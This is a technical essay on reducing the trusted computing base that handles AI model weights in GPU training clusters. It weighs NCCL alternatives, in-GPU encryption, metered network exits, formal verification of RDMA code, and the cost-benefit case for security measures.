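General-purpose libraries implement the same operation in many ways. MPICH, a library that supercomputer programs use to exchange messages, has seven algorithms for the ordinary all-reduce alone. A fixed cluster of 128 GPUs that runs fully sharded training could use only a ring all-gather, a ring reduce-scatter, one protocol and one transport. A fixed table could supply the routes, so the library wouldn't need code to detect the server's wiring. A library limited to these parts might need a few thousand lines of code, compared with NCCL's 37,000.

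It would probably be fast enough for weights. A ring of 128 GPUs has 127 steps, which at about 6 microseconds each add about 0.8 milliseconds to an all-gather. If the example model has 100 layers, gathering one layer takes about 50 milliseconds, so the delay is under 2%. The percentage would be higher for small transfers.

NCCL makes up only about 2% of the open code on the path, so replacing it hardly changes the total. The stronger reason to write a small library is that someone could review all of it or prove properties of it. Until someone does, the new code may well be less safe than NCCL, whose many users have already run into a lot of its faults.

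### Encrypting inside the GPU

*Performance Evaluation and Modeling of Cryptographic Libraries for MPI Communications* (2020) describes two message-passing libraries with built-in AES-GCM encryption, one for Ethernet and one for InfiniBand. They encrypt point-to-point transfers, all-gathers, all-to-all exchanges and broadcasts. None of these operations adds numbers together, which would be harder to support with encryption. The paper leaves key distribution to future work, and an AI cluster would need a service that gives the key only to the job's real members.

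The GPU already copies each piece of a shard into NCCL's buffer slots, so that copy is the natural place to encrypt. The job should then register only the slots, because registering the shard's own memory for speed would give the adapter access to the plaintext again.

Lee and colleagues found that the slow part of AES-GCM on a GPU is the part that detects tampering. Leaving it out would save time and still hide the weights from an eavesdropper. But flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted weights, so an attacker who controls a switch could damage the model unnoticed.

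### Keeping weights off the network

A model that fits within one group of NVLink-connected GPUs can run without sending weights over RDMA. The servers then need a network only for loading the weights and for users' text, and ordinary encrypted connections can handle both. Loading a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter takes a little over five minutes at 25 Gb/s. The GPUs are not the bottleneck, because even in a protected virtual machine, eight of them could load the model in 13 seconds at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured.

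This option suits a service that keeps the same model for weeks, but not reinforcement learning, where new weights arrive all the time. It also puts a complete copy of the model in each server, so an intruder who takes over one server gets the whole model. NVLink is also hard for outsiders to assess. *Link Wars* (2026) argues that no current interconnect has a complete specification that outsiders can test, and describes the rules for NVLink as proprietary.

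### A separate network with a metered exit

RAND's top security level calls for a completely isolated network for stored weights. A working cluster needs some exit, so the draft SL5 standard puts a hardware limit on the data rate at the boundary. If S is the number of bytes to steal and r the exit's speed in bits per second, the theft takes at least 8S/r seconds:

| What the thief sends | At 10 Mb/s | At 100 Mb/s | At 1 Gb/s |
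|---|---|---|---|
| The full model, 2 TB | 18.5 days | 44 hours | 4.4 hours |
| The model at 4 bits per parameter, 500 GB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |
| One compressed update from reinforcement learning, 20 GB | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |

The second row matters most, because a thief can compress the model before sending it and lose little quality. A training cluster sends out little besides logs and test results, so 10 Mb/s may be enough. If a popular service sends 20 tokens per second to each of 100,000 people, at about 4 bytes per token, it needs 64 Mb/s, which is enough to send out the compressed model in 17 hours. For such a service, the meter should also count totals by user and by day, and cut off traffic that has no matching requests.

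All the components inside still handle plaintext. However, a flaw in an adapter or switch is no longer enough to give a remote attacker the weights, because the attacker must also get them past the limit at the exit. The device that enforces this limit therefore needs to be simple and out of reach of the cluster's own administrators. The limit does not stop someone from copying the model to a portable drive, so the building also needs controls on storage media. It also hampers jobs that span sites, such as reinforcement learning with inference machines in another data centre.

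### One server pair, before and after

The table assumes that a GPU sends a shard to a GPU in another server over InfiniBand, using NCCL and GPUDirect RDMA, and that the shard doesn't pass through a third GPU. "Plaintext" means that a component handles unencrypted weights. "Access" means that it doesn't, but could obtain them or let someone else do so. The last column assumes that, in addition to using encryption, the operator removes the plugins, and turns ACS on and ATS off so that the IOMMU checks every request from the adapter.

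| Component type | Ordinary GPUDirect RDMA | Encryption inside the GPU | With both extra measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its firmware | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Training program and CUDA software | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Communication library | Plaintext | Plaintext | Plaintext |
| Plugins | Plaintext | Access | Absent |
| PCIe switches | Plaintext | Access | Access |
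| Network adapters | Plaintext | Access | Ciphertext only |
| Network switches and cables | Plaintext | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext only |
| Host kernel and drivers | Access | Access | Access |
| rdma-core | Access | Access | Access |
| Subnet manager | Access | Neither | Neither |
| Scheduler | Access | Access | Access |
| Key service | Absent | Access | Access |
| **Types that handle plaintext** | 7 | 3 | 3 |
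| **Types to trust in all** | 11 | 10 | 8 |

Encryption more than halves the number of component types that handle plaintext, but on its own it barely shrinks the trusted base. The main reason is that, with ACS off, nothing checks which GPU memory the adapter requests, so compromised adapter firmware could bypass the encrypted slots and read the plaintext shard. The IOMMU can prevent this if the kernel maps only the slots for the adapter, but routing transfers through the processor slows them. Even then, a hostile PCIe switch next to the GPU could forge requests that never reach the IOMMU.

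The host kernel and its GPU and RDMA drivers, by far the largest part of the open code, remain in every column. Encryption inside the GPU defends against the network and the people who run it, but only confidential computing also defends against the host.

### What researchers have proved about RDMA

Formal verification can make the code that has to stay more trustworthy. Someone specifies exactly what a program should do and proves mathematically that it does so, and a small program called a proof checker checks every step. Proving anything about RDMA software requires a precise model of what the adapter may do. *Semantics of RDMA* (Dongol) criticizes the reliance on informal manuals for the rules and reports bugs in implementations. *Semantics of Remote Direct Memory Access* (Ambal, Dongol and colleagues, 2024), which has a co-author at NVIDIA, supplied formal models for servers with x86-style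 processors.

The models confirm some surprising behaviour. In every earlier model of concurrency, a program with a single thread runs in the order its programmer wrote. With RDMA it may not, as *Sufficient Conditions for Robustness of RDMA Programs* (2026) explains, because the processor and the adapter work in parallel. This could defeat encryption inside a library:

1. The program asks the adapter to send a buffer that contains ciphertext.
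2. The program reuses the buffer for plaintext.
3. The adapter reads the buffer only now, and sends the plaintext.

The program has to wait for the adapter to report completion before the second step. *On the Verification Problem of Remote Direct Memory Access programs* (Abdulla, Atig and colleagues, 2026) models each wait as covering only one transfer, so a program with two transfers under way has to wait twice.

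Abdulla and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can determine, for every RDMA program, whether it can reach a given state. Their proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, which asks whether some sequence of positions spells the same text from two lists of words, and which no algorithm can solve in general. They designed an RDMA program in which one process guesses the positions, two others spell out the words, and a fourth compares the letters. The program can finish only if a solution exists, so a tool that could always predict whether it can finish would also solve Post's problem. Ordinary remote writes are enough for the proof.

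The result rules out a universal automatic checker, but people can still prove properties of a particular program. An algorithm can also answer the narrower question of whether a program with finitely many states behaves as if all its operations ran one at a time, in order. In the worst case, the memory this takes grows exponentially with the program's size, so a small library with fixed connections and buffers is a far better candidate for such a check than NCCL.

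*A Verified High-Performance Composable Object Library for Remote Direct Memory Access* (Ambal, Hodgkins and colleagues, 2026) moves from models to software by verifying LOCO, a library of building blocks for RDMA programs. A purpose-built library for weights could be verified in the same way, though transfers that a GPU starts itself would also need a model of the GPU.

### Collective algorithms and kernels

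The closest work on collective operations is *VSS Challenge Problem* (Hovland, 2025). Hovland extracted three of the seven all-reduce algorithms in MPICH and used a tool called CIVL to check them against the standard definition of the operation. Two passed after small changes to the code. For one of these, Hovland reports checking up to 10 processes and 10 numbers per process for sums and products, and up to 5 of each for minimums and maximums. CIVL couldn't handle the third algorithm, because it starts transfers without waiting for them to finish.

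NCCL depends on overlapping transfers in the same way, and a training job involves far more GPUs and numbers. Hovland also replaced MPICH's internal communication functions with standard ones, so the check covers the arithmetic and the order of messages but not the code that moves the data. More importantly, the check does not test for secrecy, so a library could compute every sum correctly and still send a copy of the weights to an outsider.

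The landmark in operating system verification is seL4, a microkernel (a minimal operating system core). *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, on the blog astrangeattractor, notes that the multi-core version of seL4 remains unverified because researchers lack good methods for verifying software that does several things at once. GPU servers have a hundred or more cores and run Linux. None of these projects covers the driver of an RDMA adapter or a GPU.

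### Whether proofs are becoming affordable

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, verifying NCCL would take 85 person-years, and verifying the 1.7 million lines of open code on the path would take about 3,900. Klein (2017), writing about the seL4 work, thought the effort could be reduced fivefold. With that reduction, NCCL would still take 17 person-years.

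AI has since cut the effort by much more than that, at least for simple programs. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced proofs that Anthropic and the company Theorem had made for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. If all 15 people named on Anthropic's page had worked on it full-time for a month, the total would be about 1.3 person-years, not counting computing.

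According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Nobody has to read them all, because a checker rejects any proof that is wrong. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal task for AI.

Comparing the new work with seL4 overstates what the new work proves. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The new proofs cover 239 entry points and show only that each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 MB. They assume a single thread on a RISC-V processor and a model of Linux, and they don't cover the libraries as a whole.

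Of these limits, the restriction to a single thread matters most for weight transfers, since NCCL runs a proxy thread beside thousands of GPU threads. The choice of processor is already less of an obstacle. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on x86, the type of processor in most GPU servers. The proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

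Proofs might come to take much less human work. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports translating 1,276 textbook statements between two proof languages with about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. A similar 350-fold saving would reduce NCCL's 85 person-years to three months. That is optimistic, because translating a textbook is much easier than proving new facts about concurrent code.

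It is therefore now practical to prove memory safety for the parts of this path that read messages from untrusted senders. Candidates include NCCL's connection set-up and the LLDP code in Cumulus Linux, which recently had a buffer overflow. Such code is often small and can run in a single thread. Proving that a whole communication library keeps weights secret is still a research project, though a well-funded AI company could probably attempt it for a small, fixed library.

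### What a proof would leave uncovered

A proof is only as good as its specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalise some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They welcome the fixes but point out that finding bugs doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and what to assume.

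Memory safety is the wrong property to rely on against theft, because a library can send the weights to an attacker without crashing. For encryption inside the GPU, a more useful specification would require that every byte in memory the adapter can reach is either public or ciphertext, and that no two pieces of ciphertext share both a key and a nonce. This specification still doesn't cover who receives the key, so even a perfectly verified library will deliver the weights to an impostor if the scheduler admits one.

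The proof would also depend on the hardware and its firmware behaving correctly. It would assume that the adapter follows the RDMA model, but outsiders can't read the firmware that determines whether it does. It would make a similar assumption about the GPU, whose closed firmware Gu and colleagues could study only indirectly. The proof also wouldn't cover physical effects such as Rowhammer, which in *GPUBreach* altered a GPU's page tables without breaking any of the software's rules.

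### The case for speed

There is a good case for leaving the trusted base large. GPUs that wait for the network cost money, and a slower training run may give a competitor the lead. Most of these options also leave the training program, the GPU driver and the scheduler in place, and an attacker who gets into one of those doesn't need the network. New security code has bugs of its own, and engineers under pressure tend to switch off security features that keep stopping their jobs.

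The weak point in this argument is that it treats all the options as equally expensive. Let C be the cost of a training run, s the fraction by which a measure slows it, L the loss from a theft, and Δp the reduction in the probability of theft. The measure is worth its cost if:

Δp × L > s × C

Suppose the theft of the weights would cause a loss of ten times the cost of training. A measure that slows the run by 2% is then worth its cost if it reduces the probability of theft by at least 0.2 percentage points. If a job spends a fifth of its time on all-gathers and confidential computing makes them take five times as long, the run takes 80% longer, and the required reduction is 8 points. An operator could reasonably refuse confidential computing in that case, but would find it hard to justify refusing the measure that slows the run by 2%.

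Removing plugins and compiling out unused transports barely affects speed. Metering the traffic that leaves the cluster doesn't slow traffic inside it. The next step is encryption in the network adapter's hardware, where the network supports it, because encryption inside the GPU needs software that hasn't been written yet.

A large trusted base is also becoming harder to justify. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, so every unreviewed line is a greater risk than when engineers chose these designs. A leak is also worse than a slow run, because a copied model can't be taken back, while lost money can be recovered.
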